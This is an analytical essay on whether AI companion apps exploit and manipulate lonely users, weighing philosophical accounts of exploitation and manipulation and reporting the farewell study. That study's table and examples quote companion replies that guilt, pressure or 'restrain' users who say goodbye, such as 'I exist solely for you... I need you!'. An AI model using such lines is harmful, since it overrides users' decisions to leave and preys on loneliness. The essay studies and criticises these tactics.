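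Locke then considered a ship's captain who urgently needs an anchor. Anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, but the seller charges him 5,000 because he has no choice but to pay. Locke thought this was unjust. Everyone in Dunkirk pays more because corn is scarce there, but the captain alone pays more because he is in trouble. By this standard, a companion provider may raise its price for everybody when computing becomes more expensive, but may not charge one man extra because he is grieving. The widower's $20 subscription is therefore fair, but the $60 call is unfair if other customers pay $5 for one.

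Alan Wertheimer developed a similar view in his 1996 book *Exploitation*. Actual market prices can be unfair, so he asked what something would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market where both sides are well informed and neither is under undue pressure. At that price, he argued, neither party takes special advantage of the other's poor judgement or particular vulnerability. A $60 call would be fair by this standard if calm, well-informed customers would also pay $60 for it.

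Critics reply that unequal information and pressure are often harmless. Universities charge students for knowledge the students lack, and someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich. Unfairness seems to depend on how strong the pressure is and where it came from. Paying extra is more troubling if a thief took your lunch than if you left it at home.

Companion apps raise a further difficulty for Wertheimer. Companies compete to sell companions, but only one can sell the widower the character that remembers his wife's name, so there is no market in that particular companion. The best available comparison is probably the price the company charges a new customer for the same features, because a new customer has no attachment that the company could use against them.

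### Duty, respect and power

A provider can meet Wertheimer's standard by charging lonely people the going rate. In 1987, the political philosopher Robert Goodin described exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so" and argued that it breaches a duty to protect the vulnerable. On this view, the widower's $60 call is exploitative even if every customer pays $60, because the provider used the worst moment of his night to make a sale. The ordinary subscription is probably acceptable, unless the provider found him by aiming its advertising at the bereaved.

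Goodin thought the duty applied whatever had made someone vulnerable. Hillel Steiner disagreed, arguing that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, without which the exploiter would have gained less and the victim more. For Steiner, an employer exploits a worker on $2 an hour if somebody wrongly deprived her of other jobs, but not if her skills are simply in low demand. The widower is lonely because of a death, not an injustice, so Steiner's view implies that the app doesn't exploit him. That seems too lenient to the app. Matt Zwolinski, who defends markets in many other cases, thinks it is exploitative to rescue someone stranded in the desert in exchange for everything she owns, even if she is there because she planned badly.

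One objection to Goodin is that the duty he proposes encourages recklessness. If others must hold back whenever someone is vulnerable, people can gamble and leave others to bear part of the loss. This may be a problem with failed investors, but hardly anyone becomes lonely in order to gain this protection. Goodin has more trouble saying where the protection ends. Pharmacists, undertakers and therapists all earn a living from people in need, so selling to the vulnerable cannot be wrong in itself. His view needs a way to distinguish charging an ordinary fee from pressing an advantage.

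Ruth Sample argued in her 2003 book on exploitation that exploiting people is wrong because it disrespects them. She listed three ways of failing to respect another person: neglecting what they need for their wellbeing, taking advantage of an injustice they have suffered, and treating as a commodity some aspect of them that should not be for sale. On her account, exploiters treat an unmet need as a chance to make money when they should treat it as a reason to help. Even the $20 subscription is therefore suspect if the provider takes the money without caring whether the widower gets the human company he needs.

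Her critics answer that meeting someone's needs differs from trading fairly with them. Two very poor people can make a fair exchange that leaves both in need, and a rich man can get an unfairly low price for his yacht. It is also unclear how much of a seller's need someone must meet when buying a single apple. A companion subscription raises the same question, since nobody could reasonably require a $20 product to end a man's loneliness.

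Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation in terms of power. A dominates B by getting B to treat A's power over B as a reason for doing something, and A exploits B when the purpose is to enrich A. This can happen even when the terms are fair. The company has no power over a curious new customer who pays $20. Two years later, the widower may be paying the same $20 because the company could delete the character if he stopped. In that case, on Vrousalis's account, the company exploits him even though Wertheimer would accept the price as fair.

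Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller also controls something a hungry customer wants, yet does nothing wrong by selling lunch at a normal profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats unfairness as necessary for exploitation. But the example is a weaker defense of companion providers, because a hungry customer can usually buy lunch elsewhere, while a user may not be able to get the same companion from another provider.

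None of these accounts is likely to cover every case. Kuyumcuoğlu (2023), in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor*, concludes that every theory of exploitation fails to condemn at least one standard sweatshop. With companion apps, Wertheimer's view is best at identifying exploitation when an app charges distressed users more, while Vrousalis's identifies it when a long-standing subscriber pays a normal price out of fear.

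### What ordinary people call exploitation

Until recently nobody had systematically tested which of these features people have in mind when they call something exploitative. *What exploitation is* (Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public. Participants read short scenarios about the mug trade and rated how exploitative each one was from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("maximally"), giving more than 23,000 ratings in total.

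*How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson, 2022) reports a preregistered study with 31 scenarios. Each participant read ten scenarios in all, starting with the same two controls and continuing with a random selection of the others. The philosophers could choose to read ten more. The scenarios differed mainly in whether one side exercised power and whether one side gained more. Some also included bad luck, unmet basic needs, disrespect, or power that came from an injustice.

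When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of participants saw no exploitation. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised ratings of exploitation, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ratings were especially high when the power came from an injustice, while disrespect and bad luck mattered much less. Philosophers and the public largely agreed, though philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public gave more to unequal outcomes and disrespect.

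These results fit neither a pure price theory nor a pure power theory. They suggest that people would judge a companion provider most harshly if it used its sole control of a character to get lopsided terms. The weak effect of disrespect is some evidence against Sample's account, at least as a description of how people use the word "exploitation". But the results may not apply to companions, because a mug is a simple product whose value both sides understand, and no participant had to imagine being in love with what was being sold. A survey of usage also cannot show that the deals people call exploitative are wrong.

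*The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (Jacobin, 2026), which the researchers wrote for a socialist readership, reports that participants on the left and right agreed about what exploitation is. The researchers say this vindicates the Left's structural critique of economic relations. That goes too far, because people who agree that exploitation combines power with unequal gains can still disagree about which employers have that power, or whether an AI companion company does.

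### Muldoon and Parke on cruel companionship

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) makes the fullest argument that companion apps exploit their users. It builds on cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but makes it harder to reach. Muldoon and Parke think companions can work like this for vulnerable users. The app offers intimacy, but software cannot reciprocate it, and the more a user depends on the app, the more money and data the company collects. A company can therefore profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve, which they call the engagement–wellbeing paradox.

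They describe three ways this happens. First, constant affirmation teaches users to rely on the app to manage their emotions, which makes it hard to stop using it. Second, the company has all the control. Users disclose secrets and can be hurt, while the company can change a character's personality or add new charges without their consent. Third, time spent with an undemanding companion can replace time with other people, until users lose some of the skills that human relationships require.

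Muldoon and Parke did not collect any data from users. Their own material is mainly Luka's advertising, including two Replika adverts from 2022 and 2025, which they interpret as part of a strategy to target lonely men and people with childhood trauma. Otherwise, they rely on other people's research and reporting. They cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika characters introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring requests to stop. They also cite Muldoon's book *Love Machines* (2026) for reports of users receiving audio messages that they had to pay to hear, with a caption saying that it felt "a bit intimate" to send one for the first time.

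The adverts are good evidence of whom Luka hoped to attract. The reviews show that many users complained, but not what share of users had the experience. Neither shows that anyone stayed lonely longer because of an app, and Muldoon and Parke cite research suggesting that companions can relieve loneliness. They also accept that a company can sometimes profit by giving users something they value. Their prediction about advertising has held up well. They wrote that it was not yet a primary source of income but that providers were well placed to adopt it. By August 2026, it brought in nearly half of Character.AI's revenue.

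Muldoon and Parke's essay does not explain what would make a companion app fair, so the strength of its argument depends on which account of exploitation the reader applies. Wertheimer's account is little help, because Muldoon and Parke do not argue that subscriptions cost too much. Their complaint about one-sided control fits Vrousalis's account. Their charge that companies turn intimacy into a commodity sounds like Sample's third kind of disrespect, but Sample later accepted that improper commodification is not exploitation without a prior vulnerability.

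Muldoon and Parke need Goodin's account most. Their central accusation is that companies "prey upon" unmet emotional needs, which is wrong on Goodin's view even if the customer pays a normal price and feels better afterwards. Steiner might agree in some cases. Muldoon and Parke partly blame loneliness on declining public spending on mental health and community life, and if those cuts were unjust, companies are profiting from an injustice.

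### The case for selling companionship on unfair terms

A provider could admit that its customers are lonely and its terms are unfair, and still deny doing anything wrong. The best argument for this position comes from debates about sweatshops and about traders who raise prices after disasters. Philosophers call its central premise the nonworseness claim. For a companion app the argument goes as follows:

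1. The provider may permissibly offer the user nothing.
2. The user consents to the deal.
3. The user and the provider both gain, compared with no deal.
4. The deal harms nobody else.
5. A deal that meets these conditions cannot be morally worse than no deal.
6. Anything no worse than a permissible option is itself permissible, so the provider may sell the companion even on unfair terms.

The argument is hard to dismiss because most people accept its earlier steps. Few people would blame a company for not making a chatbot. If a lonely man would rather have an overpriced companion than none, it seems odd to blame the one company that offered him something. Still, most exploitation theorists reject the nonworseness claim. For example, Kates (2022) defends the moral significance of exploitation against it in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*.

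The first premise is most plausible for new users. When the widower first opens the app, the company can turn him away and leave him as he was. After two years, offering him nothing means taking away a character he has come to rely on with the company's encouragement. The company could reply that businesses often close and owe no customer permanent service. But a right to close with fair notice does not obviously include a right to use the prospect of deletion to get more money out of him. The argument is therefore a much better defense of the first sale than of later ones.

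The first premise is false in emergencies. Vrousalis describes someone who finds a person in a pit and can save them without giving anything up. The passer-by has a duty to help, so demanding a large fee is coercive as well as exploitative, at least on a moral baseline. By the same reasoning, a provider would be wrong to charge a suicidal user for the number of a crisis line. The duty to help explains why the fee is wrong, but it does not show that exploitation is worse than neglect, because leaving the person in the pit to die still seems worse than overcharging for the rescue.

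Some philosophers conclude instead that exploitation may be no worse than doing nothing because doing nothing is worse than people assume. If so, the widower's relatives and neighbours may be more to blame than the company that sold him a companion, though this would not make the company's terms fair.

The third premise is true only if the user is better off than they would have been without the app. Without it, the widower might have sat alone or joined a bereavement group. If Muldoon and Parke are right that companions can displace other relationships, the app may have kept him from joining the group, in which case he is not clearly better off. Trials of whether companions reduce loneliness are relevant, but an average result cannot show what the widower would have done.

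A sale can also affect other people, contrary to the fourth premise. Muldoon and Parke argue that many companions present women as endlessly accommodating, and that users may come to expect the same of human partners. If so, some of the harm falls on people who never used the app. That would be a reason to object to the sale, but it would not show that the company exploited the buyer, because the person wronged would be someone else.

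The fifth premise is the most contested. Many philosophers think duties of fairness are conditional, so that nobody has to make a deal, but anyone who does must make a fair one. For example, an employer has no duty to hire anybody, but if she does hire, she may not pay a woman less than a man for the same work, even if the woman would rather have the lower wage than no job. Defenders of the nonworseness claim can insist that hiring the woman on those terms is morally no worse than not hiring her, but then they have to explain why it seems wrong.

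The argument also treats no sale as the only alternative to an unfair sale, but a company that makes a profit at $20 could charge $20. The comparison with no sale is relevant only if fair terms would put the company out of business.

Even if a deal is wrong, it may not follow that anyone should stop it. David Faraci's *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019) defends the view that an employer can wrongfully exploit a worker even though third parties should do nothing to prevent it. Zwolinski's argument about sweatshops, summarised in Wenner and Gray's *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory* (2026), gives one reason not to intervene. Labour standards raise employers' costs, and if employers move elsewhere as a result, workers lose an option they preferred. A ban on companion apps could likewise leave lonely people worse off.

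A limit on unfair terms is different, at least when the seller is a monopolist. A rescuer who may not charge a fortune may still offer to help for a reasonable fee. Only one company can sell the widower his companion, so capping what it charges him need not end the service, provided it can still cover its costs. Allen Wood, another philosopher of exploitation, instead suggests using public resources to reduce the vulnerability itself. For lonely people, that might mean paying for the bereavement group.

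### Whether consent makes an unfair deal permissible

In *Exploitation's grounding problem* (2024), Benjamin Ferguson, who also worked on the mug survey, defends unfair deals without relying on the nonworseness claim. He assumes that unfair terms are wrong unless something overrides the wrong, and argues that valid consent does. His example is an old smartwatch worth $75, which he could sell for $75 or give to his neighbour. If his consent makes both of those permissible, it is hard to see why it should fail at a price in between. People can also validly consent to buy cigarettes and lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse off, so he argues that a deal that benefits them should be easier to permit.

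One objection is that a giver wants the other person to gain, while someone who accepts an unfair price would take more if they could. Ferguson replies that this would make the same $20 sale wrong or innocent depending on the seller's private attitude, which the buyer may have no way of knowing.

Another objection is that some protections, such as the minimum wage, exist for people's benefit and cannot be waived. Ferguson answers that if a worker's interests were strong enough to create an unwaivable right to a fair deal, they would also create a right to some deal, since having no deal serves her even worse. But this reply considers one worker at a time, and the minimum wage is unwaivable partly because workers who accepted less would weaken other workers' bargaining position.

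Ferguson defends an unfair deal only if the consent to it is valid. Fraud and coercion invalidate consent, and so does pressure that disrupts a person's deliberation, as when a salesman hurries a customer so that they will not notice the terms. In such cases he thinks the unfair price is a secondary wrong, made possible by the lie or the pressure. Consent may also come in degrees, and he prefers to say that it makes a deal permissible only above some threshold.

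This view distinguishes between companion users whom the other theories can treat alike. Ferguson imagines a tenured academic who takes an underpaid side job to fund a photography hobby. She understands the terms and doesn't need the money, so he thinks the employer does not wrong her. Someone who knowingly overpays for a companion because they enjoy it is in much the same position, but the widower may not be. If he subscribed only because the company falsely promised that the character would remember everything, he was deceived into agreeing. If he bought the $60 call at two in the morning and would have refused it later that morning, pressure may have invalidated his consent, depending on how far the timing impaired his judgement.

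Goodin's followers can still dispute the central claim. A doctor who recommends an unnecessary operation for the fee does wrong even if the patient understands everything and agrees, because the doctor has a duty to look after the patient. If a company that invites lonely people to depend on it takes on a similar duty, their agreement to bad terms does not release the company from that duty. Ferguson accepts that people may be unable to waive some rights, but he says they can waive the right to a fair deal.

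## How manipulation differs from coercion and from exploitation

Ferguson's defence of unfair deals depends on valid consent, and he accepts that pressure can invalidate consent by disrupting a person's deliberation. A companion that uses guilt or curiosity to keep a user talking applies roughly this kind of pressure, which is usually called manipulation. It isn't coercion if the companion makes no threat, and it may not be exploitation if the user loses only a few minutes.

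Philosophers generally use "manipulation" for a kind of influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but they disagree about what its varieties have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, starts with ten ways a man might get a woman to change her plans. For example, he might make her feel guilty, nag her, heighten one of her fears, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know he will sulk if she refuses. All ten could reasonably count as manipulation, but it is hard to find a definition that covers them all.

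### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. An app that tests several goodbye messages and keeps whichever one holds people longest fits this description, because users see the message but not how the provider selected it.

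The definition works less well for guilt trips and nagging, which people usually notice. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues quote a user who told ChatGPT that they hated how it could "seduce me into thinking of resubscribing". The user noticed the influence and was still affected by it. One could reply that the motive is hidden even when the influence is obvious, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a phone and has no hidden motive. The reply is more convincing for companion apps, where users can notice that a character is urging them to stay and still not think about what the provider earns if they do.

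A second group of theories treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello both false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. On this view, making someone feel guilty is manipulative if they have done nothing to feel guilty about. A user who feels guilty for logging off has been tricked if nobody suffers when they leave. This view doesn't easily explain nagging and peer pressure, which need not trick anyone.

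A third group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient who is not convinced he needs a drug takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that pressure becomes coercion when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. By that standard, a companion that threatens to sulk is manipulating the user rather than coercing them, because most people could put up with the sulking.

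Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by saying that both work through mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Someone who thinks "I should go to sleep" but keeps chatting because the character is pleading makes the second kind of mistake. This probably describes many late-night conversations, but it is doubtful that all pressure works this way. A parent who buys a phone to end a child's nagging may have sensibly decided that some peace is worth the price, and so made no mistake.

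The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition can succeed because manipulation is a cluster of features that come in degrees. To judge AI companions, we need only say that manipulation bypasses or distorts a person's judgement without a threat serious enough to coerce them. Hiding the influence makes manipulation easier but isn't essential.

### Influence and gain

The philosopher Joseph Raz said that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A robber removes the victim's option of walking away unhurt with their wallet, but the victim may still reason perfectly well about the remaining options. A manipulator can interfere with the victim's reasoning while leaving every option open.

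Coercion and manipulation are ways of getting someone to do something, whereas exploitation concerns what one side gains and whether that gain is fair. An act can therefore be manipulative, exploitative, both or neither.

Suppose the widower's companion says it has been crying all evening, then offers him the $60 call that other customers get for $5. The offer is manipulative because the crying is invented to gain his sympathy, and exploitative because the provider charges him twelve times the usual price. If the app instead told him plainly that he must pay more because he is grieving, it would exploit him without manipulating him. A free companion run by a charity might use the same story about crying to get him to phone his sister. That would be manipulation without exploitation, since the charity takes nothing from him.

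The charity's good purpose does not make its method harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case in which Irving manipulates Tonya into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may be justified overall, but helping her honestly would still have been better. Coercion can also be well meant. A father who threatens to take his daughter's phone unless she stops chatting at midnight is coercing her, but he isn't exploiting her.

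Exploiters often use manipulation to get people to agree to bad terms. But manipulating a user into a longer conversation doesn't always benefit the provider, since a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for the added time.

### The farewell study

The best evidence of manipulation by companions comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp, who studied goodbyes because a goodbye clearly shows that the user wants to leave. In their preliminary work on three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before they left, and people were more likely to do so after a long conversation.

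The researchers then staged 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the companion's reply. PolyBuzz's companions replied manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies. De Freitas said the overall figure was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated", according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

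That overall figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been written to be possessive. This could explain part of the high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie, but not Replika's 31%, because the researchers created a new profile for each Replika conversation.

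They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, listed below with results from two later experiments. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Reply used in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | A plain or friendly farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
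| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?", with a complaint that the two had only begun to get acquainted | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?", with a complaint that the user owes the character an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
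| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – | – |

The researchers ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in total. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on GPT-4. They then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of the replies in the table. Afterwards, they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

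All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The promise of "one more thing" had by far the largest effect, raising the average from 0.23 messages to 3.60, which is the source of the widely quoted figure of up to 14 times more engagement. Time increased proportionally less, from 16 seconds to 98.

Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic. Angry participants didn't stay longer but wrote more, presumably to tell Jessie off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why participants stayed.

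The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. Participants answered politely in about 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. One reassured Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Hiniker and colleagues argue that chatbots can exploit social habits, such as returning a courtesy, that people follow automatically even when they know they are talking to software. The polite replies to Jessie fit that argument.

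In the second experiment, which used a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A manipulative goodbye therefore doesn't need an established relationship to work. Participants who received "one more thing" were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing.

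The third experiment tested whether the tactics could drive users away. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond all raised these ratings, while premature exit and "one more thing" did not. Participants were imagining themselves as users, so their answers may not predict what real customers would do. But if they do, a provider that wants longer conversations without losing customers has a reason to choose the tactic that arouses the most curiosity.

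In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are bad at noticing this tactic. His own data suggest something weaker, since readers in the third experiment rated "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them want to quit. The study's revised abstract, in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. This supports Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's emphasis on hidden influence, although the angry participants show that people can also respond to influence they have noticed.

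The first experiment may exaggerate the effect on people who want to leave, because its participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Some may also have thought that answering Jessie was part of the paid task. But no participant had talked to Jessie for more than fifteen minutes, and guilt might matter much more to someone who has talked to the same character for two years.

The August 2026 announcement of the revised abstract named no journal, and Chen and Hiniker still cited the study as a preprint in September. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the audit or the experiments. However, Chen and Hiniker's interviews provide separate evidence that companions resist goodbyes. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything".

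In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users in 1,300 scenarios and tested ten models as the companion. On average, the share of conversations with harmful behaviour rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven. These figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are manipulated, because they cover hate speech and sexual content as well as manipulation and control, and the simulated users were trying to provoke harmful behaviour. But the rise suggests that the farewell audit, with only four exchanges before each goodbye, could have missed behaviour that appears later.

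### Classifying the six tactics

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves. A companion could persuade someone to stay by truthfully telling them they are two questions from the end of a quiz. The six tactics mostly don't give people reasons of this kind.

"One more thing" is manipulation by trickery because it makes the user curious about something that usually doesn't exist yet. A language model writes its next message only when the conversation continues. The hook looks the most like persuasion, since wanting to hear something interesting is a good reason to stay, and it would be persuasion if the app had something specific to show and said what it was.

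Emotional neglect is the clearest case of manipulation. "I need you" invites users to feel responsible for someone who will suffer when they leave, but no one is there to suffer. Pressure to respond is also manipulative because it makes an ordinary goodbye seem rude and relies on the user's reluctance to be rude.

Premature exit is closer to the line between persuasion and manipulation. "You're leaving already?" can be a conventional way of saying that one enjoyed a conversation, and readers in the third experiment were no more likely to want to quit after seeing it than after a neutral goodbye. A mild version that truthfully mentions something left unfinished is persuasion. The version in the experiment is weak manipulation because it suggests that leaving after fifteen minutes cuts short a growing friendship.

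Ignoring a user's goodbye is manipulative if the app does it to make leaving awkward. It isn't persuasion, because it gives the user no reason to stay. But the model may also have failed to react to what the user wrote, and you can't tell which happened from a single ignored goodbye.

Restraint is the hardest tactic to classify. The character grabs the user's arm, which would be physical coercion if a person did it. Some participants reacted as though it were at least a threat, and one asked "Are you threatening me?" But the grab is only imagined, and the button that ended the conversation still worked. The message also doesn't say that anything bad will happen if the user leaves. The tactic is therefore manipulation by pressure rather than coercion, or even a serious attempt at coercion, because it uses an image of force to make an easy exit feel difficult. In a role-play that the user has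 asked for, it may be neither manipulation nor coercion, because the grab is part of the fiction.

The researchers' category also includes messages that tell users they cannot leave without permission. These can be attempted coercion. Suppose a companion says that closing the window will erase two years of memories, and the user cannot tell that this is false. The user has reason to fear this threat, and on Nozick's account a bluff coerces if it succeeds. A companion's threat to kill itself also attaches a penalty to leaving, unlike a role-played grab of the user's arm.

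### Friends also say "don't go"

A provider might object that these messages are normal between people who like each other. Friends complain when someone leaves a party early, and lovers beg each other for five more minutes. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that manipulation is often harmless or even valuable and that romance may require a fair amount of it.

Manipulation is not acceptable just because it is common. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observes that many of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation, and that otherwise decent people commit them. But the objection is right that the words alone don't determine whether a line is manipulative. A friend who says "don't go" is usually telling you truthfully that they would like you to stay, and you can reasonably take that wish into account. The companion's line imitates this information,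 but no one has the wish it expresses.

Patricia Greenspan, another philosopher, thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Friends can complain when the other leaves early, and a friend who asks you to stay gives up their own evening too. A provider gives up computing time, from which it hopes to earn money, and it can send the same plea to millions of people. Users who agree to talk to a friendly character have not thereby agreed to let a company do this.

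Some users want a jealous or clingy character, and for them a plea to stay may be part of the fiction they chose. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too heavily on companions, recommends that a companion never express jealousy, neediness or distress when users disengage. That rule is sensible for teenagers but may be too strict for adults, since a provider could keep such behaviour off unless the user asks for it. Flourish, a wellbeing app, shows that a companion can let people leave without any of these tactics, but its example can't show what this would cost a provider of romantic companions.

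### The harm of a few extra minutes

Another objection is that the harm is trivial. Even the "one more thing" hook kept people only 82 seconds longer than a friendly goodbye did, about 1% of the two hours that active Character.AI users spend on the platform each day. Someone who stayed that much longer every evening would lose about eight hours in a year, and might learn to ignore the hook long before then.

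The provider has probably done a casual user only a small wrong, but it is still a wrong, because manipulation can be objectionable even when it leaves the person no worse off. The participants had said they were leaving, and the tactics kept some of them in the conversation without making it more enjoyable.

The harm also depends on what the user was leaving to do. Hiniker and colleagues report that companions urged users to linger even when users gave a reason to go. One user had a nine o'clock curfew and didn't want to get into trouble, and the companion replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." Other users are trying to leave for good, and when a farewell makes them reconsider, as it did for the woman deleting Replika, the provider may keep them for months.

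## How loneliness, money trouble and low self-esteem open users to influence

When an AI companion pleads with users not to leave, the same plea can keep one user for a minute and another for months, partly because their circumstances differ. Someone who has not spoken to anyone in days may find it harder to close the app after reading "I need you" than someone with a partner in the next room. Philosophers and lawyers would call the isolated user vulnerable, meaning that something about them or their situation makes them easier to harm, or to influence against their own interests.

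### Where vulnerability comes from

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sorted vulnerability by its source in a 2014 collection of essays. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, since everyone has a body that can fail and needs other people. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as a bereavement, a lost job or a move to a new city, and is often temporary. Pathogenic vulnerability is a kind of situational vulnerability caused by abusive or unjust relationships and institutions. The term also covers attempts to help a person that leave them more vulnerable.

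One person can have all of these vulnerabilities. The widower who pays $20 a month for a companion has an inherent need for company, which his wife's death has left unmet. If the app then takes up the evenings he used to spend with friends, until he has nobody else to talk to, his dependence on it is pathogenic. The source of a vulnerability affects who should answer for it, because the provider had no part in his wife's death but may have done much to create his dependence.

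In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo object that the law usually treats vulnerability as a status a person either has or lacks. American privacy law, for example, gives young children special protection from data collection until they reach a set age. An adult who drinks to cope with trauma belongs to no protected group, however attached he becomes to a chatbot. DiPaola and Calo prefer the bioethicist Florencia Luna's description of vulnerability as "a layer and not a label". People gain and lose layers as their situation changes, and everyone has some at some time.

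If vulnerability depends on a person's situation, a company that designs part of that situation can make someone newly vulnerable. For example, after Sony stopped making parts for AIBO, the robot dog it launched in the 1990s, some owners held funerals for their dogs. About twenty years after the original, Sony brought out a new version for $2,900, with a $300-a-year cloud subscription that enables the dog to "grow" and "develop". Becoming fond of the dog is enough to expose an owner to Sony's pricing, even if they aren't bereaved, poor or insecure.

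DiPaola and Calo distinguish between interference with people's decisions, their social lives and their sense of who they are. A companion app could hypothetically interfere with decisions by offering erotic chat late at night, when users are most susceptible. A robot vacuum cleaner could exploit its owner's social habits by acting sad until they bought a software upgrade. Interference with identity is more speculative, but DiPaola and Calo point to a testimonial on Replika's website in which a user calls the character a role model for being kinder. That influence sounds benign, but it shows how deeply a character can affect the way someone sees themselves. They also warn that technology companies have a reason to exaggerate their power over people, because advertisers pay for that power.

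If everyone is vulnerable, the word may no longer help a regulator decide whom to protect. Luna's layers of vulnerability partly solve this problem, because they come in degrees and specify what a person is vulnerable to. But they are hard to apply. A provider can ask for a birth date, but to find out who is lonely it would have to study users' private conversations, and the same knowledge would help it sell to them. Rules based on a status such as age, however, can overlook people. When Italy's regulator acted against Replika in 2023, it was worried about children, and the response from Luka, Replika's maker, devastated adults who had fallen in love with their characters.

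### Vulnerable users and exploited users

Loneliness can leave a user open to exploitation, but a provider exploits that user only if it gains by taking unfair advantage of the loneliness. DiPaola and Calo start from the view that it is wrong to take advantage of vulnerable people or to make people vulnerable for that purpose, but neither principle makes it wrong to sell something to a vulnerable person.

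Treating vulnerability and exploitation as the same thing would condemn a charity that ran a free companion for the bereaved, and would suggest that lonely adults cannot make sensible choices about how to spend their evenings. A widower may know why he pays for a companion app and be right that he is better off with it. Equating the two can also hide the exploitation of people who have no obvious weakness. A provider can still have power over a well-paid user with plenty of friends if it holds the only copy of a character they love.

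To show that a provider exploits a vulnerability, researchers have to show that the user's circumstances make the companion more valuable to them, that this added value gives the provider some influence over what they do, and that the provider uses that influence for unfair gain. Researchers have mostly studied the earlier steps.

### Loneliness, attachment and the cost of leaving

A lonely person values a companion because it answers at any hour and asks how the day went, and the relief gives them a reason to come back. Over several months, the user tells the character things that nobody else knows, so leaving means losing a shared history as well as a pastime. A user with few friends also has few other people to turn to, and few who might point out how much time the app takes up. A price rise or a plea to stay therefore has more force than it would have had in the first week.

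There is experimental evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness. Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell study, and his colleagues tested this in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. According to Bhat's (2025) summary of this line of work in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, companions reduced self-reported loneliness as effectively as a brief interaction with a person, and more than solitary activities such as browsing or watching videos. A week-long experiment showed a consistent reduction. The effect seemed to depend especially on whether people felt heard.

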